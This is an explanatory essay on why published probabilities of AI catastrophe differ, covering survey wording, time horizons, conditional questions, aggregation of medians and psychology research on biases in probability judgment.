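# How time horizon and conditional framing change stated AI catastrophe probabilities

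## What a probability of AI catastrophe leaves unsaid

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, and individual scientists and executives. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". The published estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun below 0.01%. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about what AI will do, and some arises because people answered different questions. The periods they had in mind ranged from the next five years to the rest of the century, and some people assumed that machines as capable as people will exist, while others allowed for the chance that they won't.

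Two studies from mid-2026 seem to contradict each other. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2030. The median answer was 0.08% assuming slow AI progress and 1% assuming rapid progress. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts a similar question about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for 18 of the 24, and their average answer for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

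The gap is at least tenfold and perhaps a few hundredfold, but the word "catastrophe" covers very different events in the two studies.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization |
| Horizon | By 2030 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
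| Condition | AI progress is slow, or AI progress is rapid | Nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards |
| Answer format | One probability for each date; median of the panel | Probabilities spread over five levels of severity; mean of the panel |

Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the two death tolls differ by a factor of 800, and a sufficiently expensive cyberattack could meet the lower standard without killing anyone. We can check this explanation against the institute's own survey, in which the same experts also considered a much smaller event, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid progress) for the global catastrophe by the same year. The same panel can therefore give a very low probability for one kind of disaster and a high one for another.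 The two studies are compatible, though that doesn't prove that the two sets of experts agree.

### The four parts of the question

A probability of catastrophe has a definite meaning only once four things are fixed: the outcome, the horizon, the condition and the answer format.

A probability of AI catastrophe depends on which outcome is being forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so. The organizers defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median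 AI expert put catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 12% and extinction at 3%, a fourfold difference. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, a nearly sixfold difference.

Both thresholds are severe. A nuclear war would very probably leave more than 5,000 people alive in bunkers and on remote islands, as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out in *the extinction tournament*. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet even the 10% threshold, because Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. Extinction also implies catastrophe, since a population can't fall from 8 billion to 5,000 by 2100 without losing far more than a tenth of its members in some five-year period. A forecaster who gives extinction a higher probability than catastrophe has therefore made a mistake.

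Permanent disempowerment doesn't fit into that nesting. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would count under this wording but not under the tournament's. An engineered plague that killed a fifth of humanity, after which societies recovered, would count as a catastrophe in the tournament but not in the survey. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if humanity could eventually recover from it and existential if it could not. No fixed multiplier converts the probability of one of these outcomes into the probability of another. In casual use, "doom" can mean any of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while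 others include the collapse of civilization.

The horizon is the date by which, or the period within which, the event must happen for a forecast to count. Famous estimates often lack one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% for human extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". The article gives no date for any of the three. The date can matter a great deal, as in a smaller project that Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The project brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The sceptics gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the worried group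 gave it 25%, a figure 250 times as high. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%.

A conditional probability is the chance of an event given a condition, which is anything the respondent must take as true. An unconditional probability makes no such assumption and averages over all the ways the future may go. The condition can concern technology, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) by 2070, or policy. For example, Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to assume that governments and companies take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, even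 though the experts hadn't changed their minds about AI.

The answer format is the form in which people state their belief. A fixed-year question names a year and asks for the probability that the event happens by then. A fixed-probability question names a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which it is reached. A two-step timing question asks whether the event will happen by some distant date and then, assuming it does, when. The 62% for a smaller AI disaster by 2050 came from a two-step question. Assuming such a disaster happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying 62% by 50% gives about 31% by 2035, though this figure will need a caveat. The two-step form suits events that may never happen, because a person who puts the total chance of catastrophe at 10% cannot name a year by which it reaches 50%.

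### From yearly risk to a probability by a date

Horizons become easier to compare once one thinks of risk as something that accumulates. Let F(T) be the cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by time T. The survival probability S(T) = 1 − F(T) is the chance that it hasn't. The hazard, h, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. When time runs continuously, h is a rate per year, and the three quantities obey

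S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt), and F(T) = 1 − S(T).

The integral adds up the hazard from now until T. The exponential is needed because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in earlier years.

If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, its integral over 10 years is 0.01, so S is exp(−0.01), or about 0.990, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe is about 1%. Over 100 years the integral is 0.1, S is about 0.905, and the cumulative probability is 9.5%. This is slightly less than 100 times 0.1% because each year's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. Over 1,000 years the cumulative probability is 63%. Someone who holds this view could therefore correctly give a probability of 1%, 9.5% or 63%, depending on the time horizon.

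A single probability doesn't show how the risk varies from year to year (the hazard curve). If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year for the next decade and zero afterward, the probability is about 9.6% over both 10 years and 100 years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives nearly the same 100-year probability, about 9.5%, but a 10-year probability of only about 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to the answers of Karger's two groups, if we treat each group as a single person. The sceptics gave 0.1% by 2100. If the yearly risk over those roughly 75 years stayed constant afterwards, the total would be only about 1.3% over 1,000 years. Their 30% over that period must come from the wider set of outcomes, from a yearly risk that rises after 2100, or from both. The worried group gave 25% by 2100, which at a constant yearly risk would come to about 98% over 1,000 years. Yet they said 40%, even for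 a broader set of outcomes. They must think that most of the danger comes early, and that the yearly risk drops steeply if humanity gets through this century.

### Three tests of coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Coherent estimates can still be badly wrong, but anyone can check their coherence today, without waiting for 2100. For estimates of AI catastrophe, this check consists of three tests.

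The date test requires that the probability F never be lower for a later date than for an earlier one, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

The weighted-average test ties conditional answers to unconditional ones. If A is the arrival of AGI by 2070 and C is a catastrophe by 2100, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

Someone who thinks AGI by 2070 is 50% likely, and who puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% if it comes and 0.4% if it doesn't, must give an unconditional estimate of 4.2% to be consistent. The unconditional estimate always has to lie between the two conditional ones. If a person gives 2% unconditionally, 5% with AGI and 3% without it, those estimates are inconsistent however likely they think AGI is.

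Under the same-curve test, a person's fixed-year and fixed-probability answers must fall on one curve. With the constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the cumulative probability reaches 10% after about 105 years and 50% after about 693. A person with that view should answer 10% when asked for the chance within 105 years, and 105 years when asked how long the chance takes to reach 10%.

Different answers to two framings are an error only if they fail one of these tests. The experts' 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction pass them all. So do 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, since giving the same number for both would imply that the pace of AI makes no difference to the danger. However, when Grace and colleagues split their respondents at random between the two timing formats, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more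 cheaply than human workers) was 34 years away in one half and 17 in the other. Random halves of a large sample should hold much the same beliefs, so a gap that large suggests that the answers fail the same-curve test.

The tests apply to what one person believes at one time, or to what comparable groups believe. They don't apply when the people, the date and the wording all change together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from one that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The paper lists five likely reasons for the difference: a self-selected audience, a different population, an added parenthetical about "unimpeded" development, ranges to tick instead of a free number, and a gap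 of more than two years. The data don't show how much each reason contributed, and none of them requires anyone's beliefs to be incoherent. Better wording doesn't resolve every disagreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive and concludes that differing definitions explain some of the dispute, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

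### Why medians can fail when every member passes

Most published figures are group medians, and the weighted-average test needs care when applied to them. In a simple example, three forecasters all think there is no risk of catastrophe by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070.

| | AGI by 2070 | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Catastrophe, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
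| Chloe | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |

In each person's row, the first number times the second gives the third. This doesn't hold for the medians in the bottom row, since 50% of 10% is 5% but the median unconditional answer is 2%. This is because each median is a different person's answer (Ben's for AGI, Ana's for the conditional risk and Chloe's for the unconditional risk). The averages don't multiply correctly either. They are 50%, 10.3% and 3.8%, and half of 10.3% is about 5.2%.

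Pooling linked judgments can give inconsistent results even when each person's judgments are consistent. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give the example of three economists who estimate output per worker, the number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two. Each economist's estimates are consistent, but their medians for the first two imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while their median for GDP itself is 2,900 billion. Dietrich and List still judge that the median performs reasonably well overall, partly because a few extreme answers can't move it far.

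The other two tests still work on medians. If every member's probability for 2050 is at least as high as their probability for 2030, the median for 2050 will be at least as high as the median for 2030. In a group with an odd number of members, the median probability reaches 50% in the year when a majority of members have reached 50%, which is also the median of the years they would name. (Averages keep the first property but can lose the second.) So if a panel's medians are lower for later years, or trace two different curves, at least one member is incoherent. But a panel's medians can fail the weighted-average test even if every member is coherent.

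Norman Dalkey, who helped devise the Delphi method of polling experts in rounds, argued that no consistent way of combining individual probabilities exists. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* disputes his theorem's assumption that a group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for it, whatever the event is. Without that assumption, a group can pool its members' estimates of some quantities and calculate the rest from them. Ana, Ben and Chloe could pool their estimates for AGI and for the conditional risk, then calculate 5%, or they could pool their final answers and report 2%. The rules of probability don't determine which method is better.

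With the individual answers, it is simpler to do the calculation for each person and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this to find what share of all catastrophic risk its experts attribute to AI. The median of the respondents' individual ratios was about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. By contrast, the 31% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2035 is the product of two medians, and the median of the experts' individual products could be higher or lower.

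## Laboratory research on how people judge time spans and hypothetical cases

Psychologists began testing whether people's probability estimates were consistent decades before anyone surveyed AI researchers about extinction. They usually assign people at random to different versions of a question, then compare answers that ought to match or add up. In the classic experiments, people answered questions about floods, heart attacks, stock indexes and the fall of a government. Their mistakes suggest what to expect when the question is about a catastrophe decades away.

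### Three months or six

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the team that won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, held from 2011 to 2015. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgment, predicted that most of their forecasters would neglect the time allowed for an event. In earlier experiments, people had valued saving 2,000 migratory birds about as highly as saving 200,000, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity. Kahneman expected that forecasters asked whether a government would fall would similarly weigh the arguments for and against, settle on a number, and give that number whatever the deadline.

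Mellers tested the prediction on several questions, including one about the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad. One random group judged whether the regime would fall within three months, and another whether it would fall within six. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report the answers in *Superforecasting* (2015). The last column below shows the six-month figure calculated from each three-month answer, assuming the monthly risk stayed the same.

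| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

A regular forecaster who believed both 40% and 41% would have to think that Assad's regime, if it survived the first three months, had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. The superforecasters' figures imply a drop from 15% to about 11%, which someone could reasonably believe.

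The Assad result was an extreme case. On other questions, regular forecasters adjusted for the time span, but too little. Tetlock also gave the windows as six and twelve months in a class that Edge (2015) published, so the design details are a little uncertain.

If the same habit affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, separate groups asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100 will give answers that are too close together. That alone wouldn't show whether the early answers are too high or the late ones too low. On the Assad question, regular forecasters' probabilities were 2.7 times as high as the superforecasters' over three months and 1.7 times as high over six, which hints that the habit distorts short-horizon forecasts more. But this did not test forecasts of rare or distant events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's questions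 generally looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organizers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

In an experiment covering longer spans, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random. The average estimates were 14% for death in hospital, 26% for death after leaving hospital but within a year, 55% for death between one and ten years later, and 69% for survival beyond ten years.

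Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Adding the three answers about death gives a 95% chance of dying within ten years, while subtracting the 69% chance of surviving longer from 100% gives 31%. The estimate of the ten-year risk therefore depends on which groups of physicians it comes from.

The study was a test of support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

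P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A. When someone splits A into parts A₁ and A₂ that together cover exactly the same ground, their combined support is at least as great as that of the undivided description:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Splitting can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to ones they already knew about. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory to cases where people judge an explicit list as a single item. Even when every possibility is listed, people can give the list a lower probability than the total they give its parts when judging them separately.

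Suppose someone's support for "AI causes a catastrophe this century" is 1 and their support for "it doesn't" is 9. They will answer 1/10, or 10%. Four similar people are then each asked about a different quarter of the century, and how likely it is that the first catastrophe falls in those 25 years. Naming a period makes it easier to picture what could go wrong in it, so suppose the support for each quarter is 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the support for the alternative stays at 9, each person answers 0.5/9.5, or 5.3%. The four answers add up to 21%, about twice the 10% given for the whole century.

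Support theory therefore implies that people's separate probabilities for each period or cause will add up to more than the probability they give for catastrophe in general. It also implies that people should give catastrophe a lower probability when the question spells out ways humanity might come through safely.

Redelmeier and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the physicians took a question about death between one and ten years as a hint that this outcome was fairly likely. First, they had told the physicians that other physicians were judging other outcomes. Second, they asked medical students about the same patient with only two possibilities. Half gave a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and the other half gave a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. If people overrated whatever outcome the question mentioned, the total should have been well above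 100%.

These results don't show that the undivided question gets a more accurate answer. The physicians judging the heart attack patient overestimated the published frequency of every outcome, so splitting the question made their estimates worse. In another part of the study, 59 hospital doctors judged the cause of a patient's abdominal pain. Those given two named diagnoses put 50% on "none of the above". Those given three more, including appendicitis, put a total of 69% on the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The higher figure may well be more accurate, if the doctors given the short list had overlooked appendicitis. The research covers expert judges and periods of ten years or more, but none of the probabilities were close to those in the extinction debate.

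### The pull toward equal shares

A survey can prevent totals above 100% by making each person divide 100% among a set of options, but people's answers then tend to shift toward equal shares. Fox and Clemen (2005) call this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* and suggest that people start from an equal split and adjust it too little for what they know.

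Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe two of the experiments. In the first, members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people, forecast the size of their own society in five years. Half saw five ranges with only the top one above 1,000 members, and the other half saw five ranges with four above 1,000. In the second, business students forecast the year-end level of two stock indexes, the familiar NASDAQ and the unfamiliar Jakarta index. One form offered "4,000 or below" as one of four options, while the other split that range into three of the four options.

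The pull can be put into numbers by treating an answer as a weighted average,

answer = w × k/n + (1 − w) × b,

where k of the n options make up the event, b is what the person would say without any pull, and w is the weight on equal shares. The two median answers to each question are enough to solve for w.

| Event | Equal shares | Median answers | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members | 20% or 80% | 12% or 27% | 0.25 |
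| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% or 75% | 25% or 50% | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% or 75% | 25% or 75% | 1 |

The students leaned toward equal shares much more when they knew little about the index. They rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and their median answers were exactly the equal shares. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7, and this tendency was half as strong.

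Suppose someone would otherwise put the risk of AI catastrophe this century at 10%, and the decision analysts' weight of 0.25 applies to them. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they answer 20%. If the form lists ten separate decades for the catastrophe, plus "not this century", ten of the eleven options are catastrophes and their total rises to about 30%. If it lists one catastrophe and four kinds of good future, they say 12.5%. The same mechanism would move the expected date, because a form that lists each of the next ten years separately but groups 2037–2100 together would lead people to put more probability on the next ten years.

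A question's wording can suggest how many possibilities to consider, even when it doesn't list them. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which students gave a median of 30% when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week. When the question was whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, the median was 15%. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Most questions about AI catastrophe suggest two possibilities, which would pull small probabilities upward.

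However, a weight of 0.25 can't apply to everyone who answers such questions. On a yes-or-no question, it would rule out any answer below 12.5%, but the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which requires a weight below 0.01 in this simple model. Either the pull almost disappears for people who are confident that an event is rare, or it multiplies their odds instead of adding percentage points. The experiments on stock indexes and membership numbers can't distinguish these possibilities.

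The format used by Saeri and colleagues is more vulnerable to people splitting probability evenly across the options. It had five levels of severity, so an even split would put 20% on a catastrophic outcome, close to the experts' 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The match could be a coincidence, and the answers fell when the experts assumed pragmatic precautions, which wouldn't happen if they were just splitting evenly. Repeating the survey with a different number of levels would still be worthwhile.

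A recent replication supports the basic finding but suggests that it is weaker than the early studies implied. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original experiments with 603 Americans, according to Espinosa's *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (2025). At least eight of eleven effects went in the original direction, but seven of those were smaller, and two could not be distinguished from zero.

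### Assuming that something is true

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election, in which 97 undergraduates imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Ford victory then thought a Ford victory more likely than did those who imagined a Carter victory. Other researchers got similar results by asking people to explain why a football team might win.

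Koehler (1991) reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that imagining and explaining work in the same way. In both, people temporarily treat a possibility as true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. Meanwhile, they interpret evidence in its favour and look less hard for alternatives. This makes them more confident in the possibility, and some of the added confidence remains afterward. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their belief in it.

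A conditional question is such a task. People told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 may afterward think this more likely than they did before. The second step of a two-step timing question could have the same effect. The order of the questions therefore matters, because people who go on to estimate other risks, or who return to the first step and revise it, may give answers that are too high.

The probability of the outcome given the condition may be too high as well. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, asked 30 students to imagine a person who hears a word and replies with the first word that comes to mind. For each of 45 word pairs, the students estimated what percentage of people would reply to the first word with the second. The true percentages, known from earlier surveys, averaged 9.4%, while the students' estimates averaged 49.6%. Every student's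 average estimate was too high, and so was the group's average for every pair.

Koriat and colleagues think that seeing an outcome changes how people interpret the condition. Once people see a reply to a word, they notice the features of the word that lead to that reply, and other replies come to mind less easily. A question that mentions AGI and then catastrophe may similarly bring to mind dangerous kinds of AGI. Another group asked about AGI and lasting prosperity might think of safe kinds, and the two groups' answers could add up to more than 100%. Earlier studies had found that people became less biased when they explained how things could turn out differently, but in the word experiments, prompting students to consider other replies did little to correct their inflated estimates.

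This bias is hard to detect in a survey, because a coherent person should also report a higher probability of catastrophe given AGI than overall. It shows up only in the weighted-average test. The forecaster in the earlier example passed that test with 50% for AGI, 8% for catastrophe with it, 0.4% without it and 4.2% overall. If the wording of the conditional question raises the 8% to 12%, the weighted average rises to 6.2%, but the forecaster may still answer 4.2% when asked directly for the overall probability.

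A third of the pairs in the word task resembled rare events, in that nobody in the earlier surveys had given the reply in question. The students' average guess for these pairs was still 8.4%. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments with mock jurors who considered whether an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. They took this unlikely explanation more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Both results suggest that people can inflate small probabilities in this way, but neither concerns an event decades away.

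### Detailed scenarios

Adding a detail to a prediction cannot make it more likely, since every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which B happens. People who rate A and B together as more likely than B alone commit the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the fallacy affects forecasts of events that their respondents considered very unlikely.

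In April 1982, researchers asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The typical answer was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

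That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The typical forecaster gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. For a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, the figure was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These typical answers are geometric means, which suit numbers that vary by large factors.)

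Tversky and Kahneman explain this by how people answer conditional questions. It is easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded Poland than to judge the chance of both events, so people start from the conditional probability, which is fairly high, and adjust it downward too little. We should therefore expect "AI helps terrorists to design a virus that kills most of humanity by 2100" to get too high a probability compared with "most of humanity dies by 2100", at least when separate groups judge them.

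Scenarios can also lead people to underestimate risk. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in stories favours outcomes that depend on a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Someone who pictures one route to an AI catastrophe in detail may overestimate the risk from that route and still underestimate the total risk from all the others. This effect has the best evidence on rare events of any discussed here, including estimates as low as those of some AI sceptics. However, the forecasters were looking less than two years ahead.

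### How far the results apply to experts

People who doubt that these findings matter for expert surveys can point to the choice of participants. *Developing expert political judgment*, a paper on the tournament that Tetlock and Mellers's team won, criticizes earlier research for relying too much on students who had little reason to try hard. Mellers and colleagues (2015) argue in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that tournament incentives bring out abilities that laboratory studies of ordinary performance miss. On the Assad question, the superforecasters largely avoided an error that the regular forecasters made, which supports this argument.

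Superforecasters' skill also seems to extend beyond forecasting. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates a set of reasoning problems, and the superforecasters did at least as well as the others. The problems involved choosing informative evidence and updating on it, but not judging different time spans or splitting an event into parts.

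Experts showed these effects too in several of the studies. Physicians gave the estimates behind the 164% figure, decision analysts' estimates shifted with the ranges on the form, and professional forecasters rated an invasion plus a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone. Mellers and colleagues note that experts tend to judge well when they get regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn from it, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. Nobody gets feedback on forecasts of human extinction. AI researchers know far more about AI than the students knew about the Jakarta stock market, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen.

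*Long range subjective probability* describes the more radical view of some scholars that long-range forecasting is impossible because small disturbances compound over time. If they are right, no expert's probability for 2100 deserves much trust. But probabilities can be coherent without foresight, since a person who knows nothing about the future can still see that a flood with an earthquake is no more likely than a flood.

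The direction of these effects seems safer to apply to surveys of AI risk than their size. Even among experts, the physicians' total was 1.6 times what it should have been, while mentioning an invasion of Poland raised the forecasters' answer by a factor of 3.4. These numbers vary too much between tasks to correct any survey's results. Measuring the effect on extinction forecasts requires randomizing the wording of the extinction question.

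## Survey experiments on the wording of the extinction question

AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, ran a wording experiment in its October 2023 survey of AI researchers. It emailed about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people its emails reached. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues found two dates, 17 years apart, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). At the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

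AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used three versions of the extinction question. Half the respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A quarter answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The remaining quarter estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause such an outcome, with no time limit, as in the first version. The medians and means below come from the survey, and the 95% confidence intervals for the means are calculated from the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report.

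| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean (95% interval) | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% (15.0–17.4%) | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% (12.7–16.1%) | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% (17.4–21.4%) | 51% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The software assigned the questions at random, so any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the wording.

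### The hundred-year limit

Adding the time limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 3.9, so the limit may have had no effect on the mean. It had a clearer effect on the share of people answering 10% or more, which fell by six points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 11. Both changes are in the direction the date test requires.

The effect may be so small because the researchers overlooked the time limit, much as Tetlock and Mellers's regular forecasters did when asked whether Assad would fall within three or six months. But if all the researchers had overlooked it, a six-point gap between the two groups would appear by chance in only about one in 80 surveys. The gap is therefore some evidence that at least a few of them took the limit into account. This evidence is weaker than the one-in-80 figure suggests, because three groups can be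 compared in several ways, and one comparison may well look unusual by chance.

The other reading is that the researchers noticed the limit but think nearly all the danger falls within it. Dividing one mean by the other puts 89% of the risk in the next 100 years, though given sampling error the share could be anywhere from about three-quarters to all of it. This belief is reasonable. A constant yearly risk would add up to near certainty over all future time, so someone who answers 16% without a limit must expect the risk to fall almost to zero at some point. Someone who thinks the danger comes with the arrival of HLMI, which the survey's combined forecast gave even odds of happening by 2047, would expect most of it this century. But the same survey's forecast for machines that can do every occupation did not reach even odds until 2116, and someone with that date in mind should put much more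 of the risk beyond the limit.

Respondents who saw no date may also have assumed one, and "the next century or so" is an obvious choice. Both groups would then have answered the same question, so their similar answers would not be a mistake. A 100-year limit can't distinguish these explanations because it excludes so little of the period people are worried about. A ten-year limit would have been more informative, since a researcher who gives HLMI even odds by 2047 ought to give a much lower probability of extinction by 2033 than within 100 years. For the same reason, the small effect found here doesn't show how much answers would change if the question named 2030 or 2050.

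### Why a narrower question got a higher answer

AI advances could cause extinction without humans losing control of AI, for example if terrorists used a system that works exactly as intended to design a virus. Every extinction that counts under the "inability to control" wording also counts under the broader one, so the narrower question should get an equal or lower answer. Instead, the mean answer to the narrower question was 3.2 points higher, with an interval of 0.9 to 5.5.

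Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. If the two wordings produced the same average, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one survey in 100. Grace and colleagues also asked both questions in the 2022 AI Impacts survey and found means of 15.7% for the broad wording (149 people) and 20.5% for the narrow one (162 people). Those groups were too small to be conclusive on their own, but combining the two years gives a gap of about 3.5 points, which would occur by chance roughly one time in 600.

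The effect looks so large in the medians because people round their answers. With the broad wording, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median was 5%, the usual round number below 10%. With the narrow wording, 51% did, so the median was 10%. A shift of four percentage points thus doubled the median. Rounding can't explain the difference in means, because both groups presumably rounded in the same way.

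The result looks like a mild case of the conjunction fallacy. Loss of control is a familiar, vivid scenario, and naming it may have brought to mind dangers that the broader question left vague. The mean answer to the narrow question was 1.2 times the mean for the broader one. The ratio was 1.4 when Tversky and Kahneman added an earthquake to a question about a flood.

But the wording is also ambiguous. A hurried reader could take the "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as given and answer how likely extinction would be in that case, which can reasonably be higher than the overall risk. The published results don't show how many people read the question this way. Until that is known, the 10% is a poor estimate of the probability the researchers assign to extinction from loss of control, because either the wording inflated it or they were answering a different question.

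This also affects an argument that Katja Grace, who leads the survey, makes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that if one random group puts the risk at 5% or more within a century, and another puts it at 5% or more from one particular cause, then the researchers as a whole must put the total risk at 5% or more. The step from a century to all time is sound, but the step from one cause to all causes is sound only if naming the cause didn't raise the answers, and it probably did. Her conclusion still holds because the broad question also had a median of 5%.

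### Assuming that HLMI exists

Earlier in the survey, nearly everyone (2,704 people) answered a question about HLMI's long-run impact on humanity, on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes. According to AI Impacts, respondents on average put 23% on "extremely good", 29% on "on balance good", 21% on "more or less neutral", 18% on "on balance bad" and 9% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

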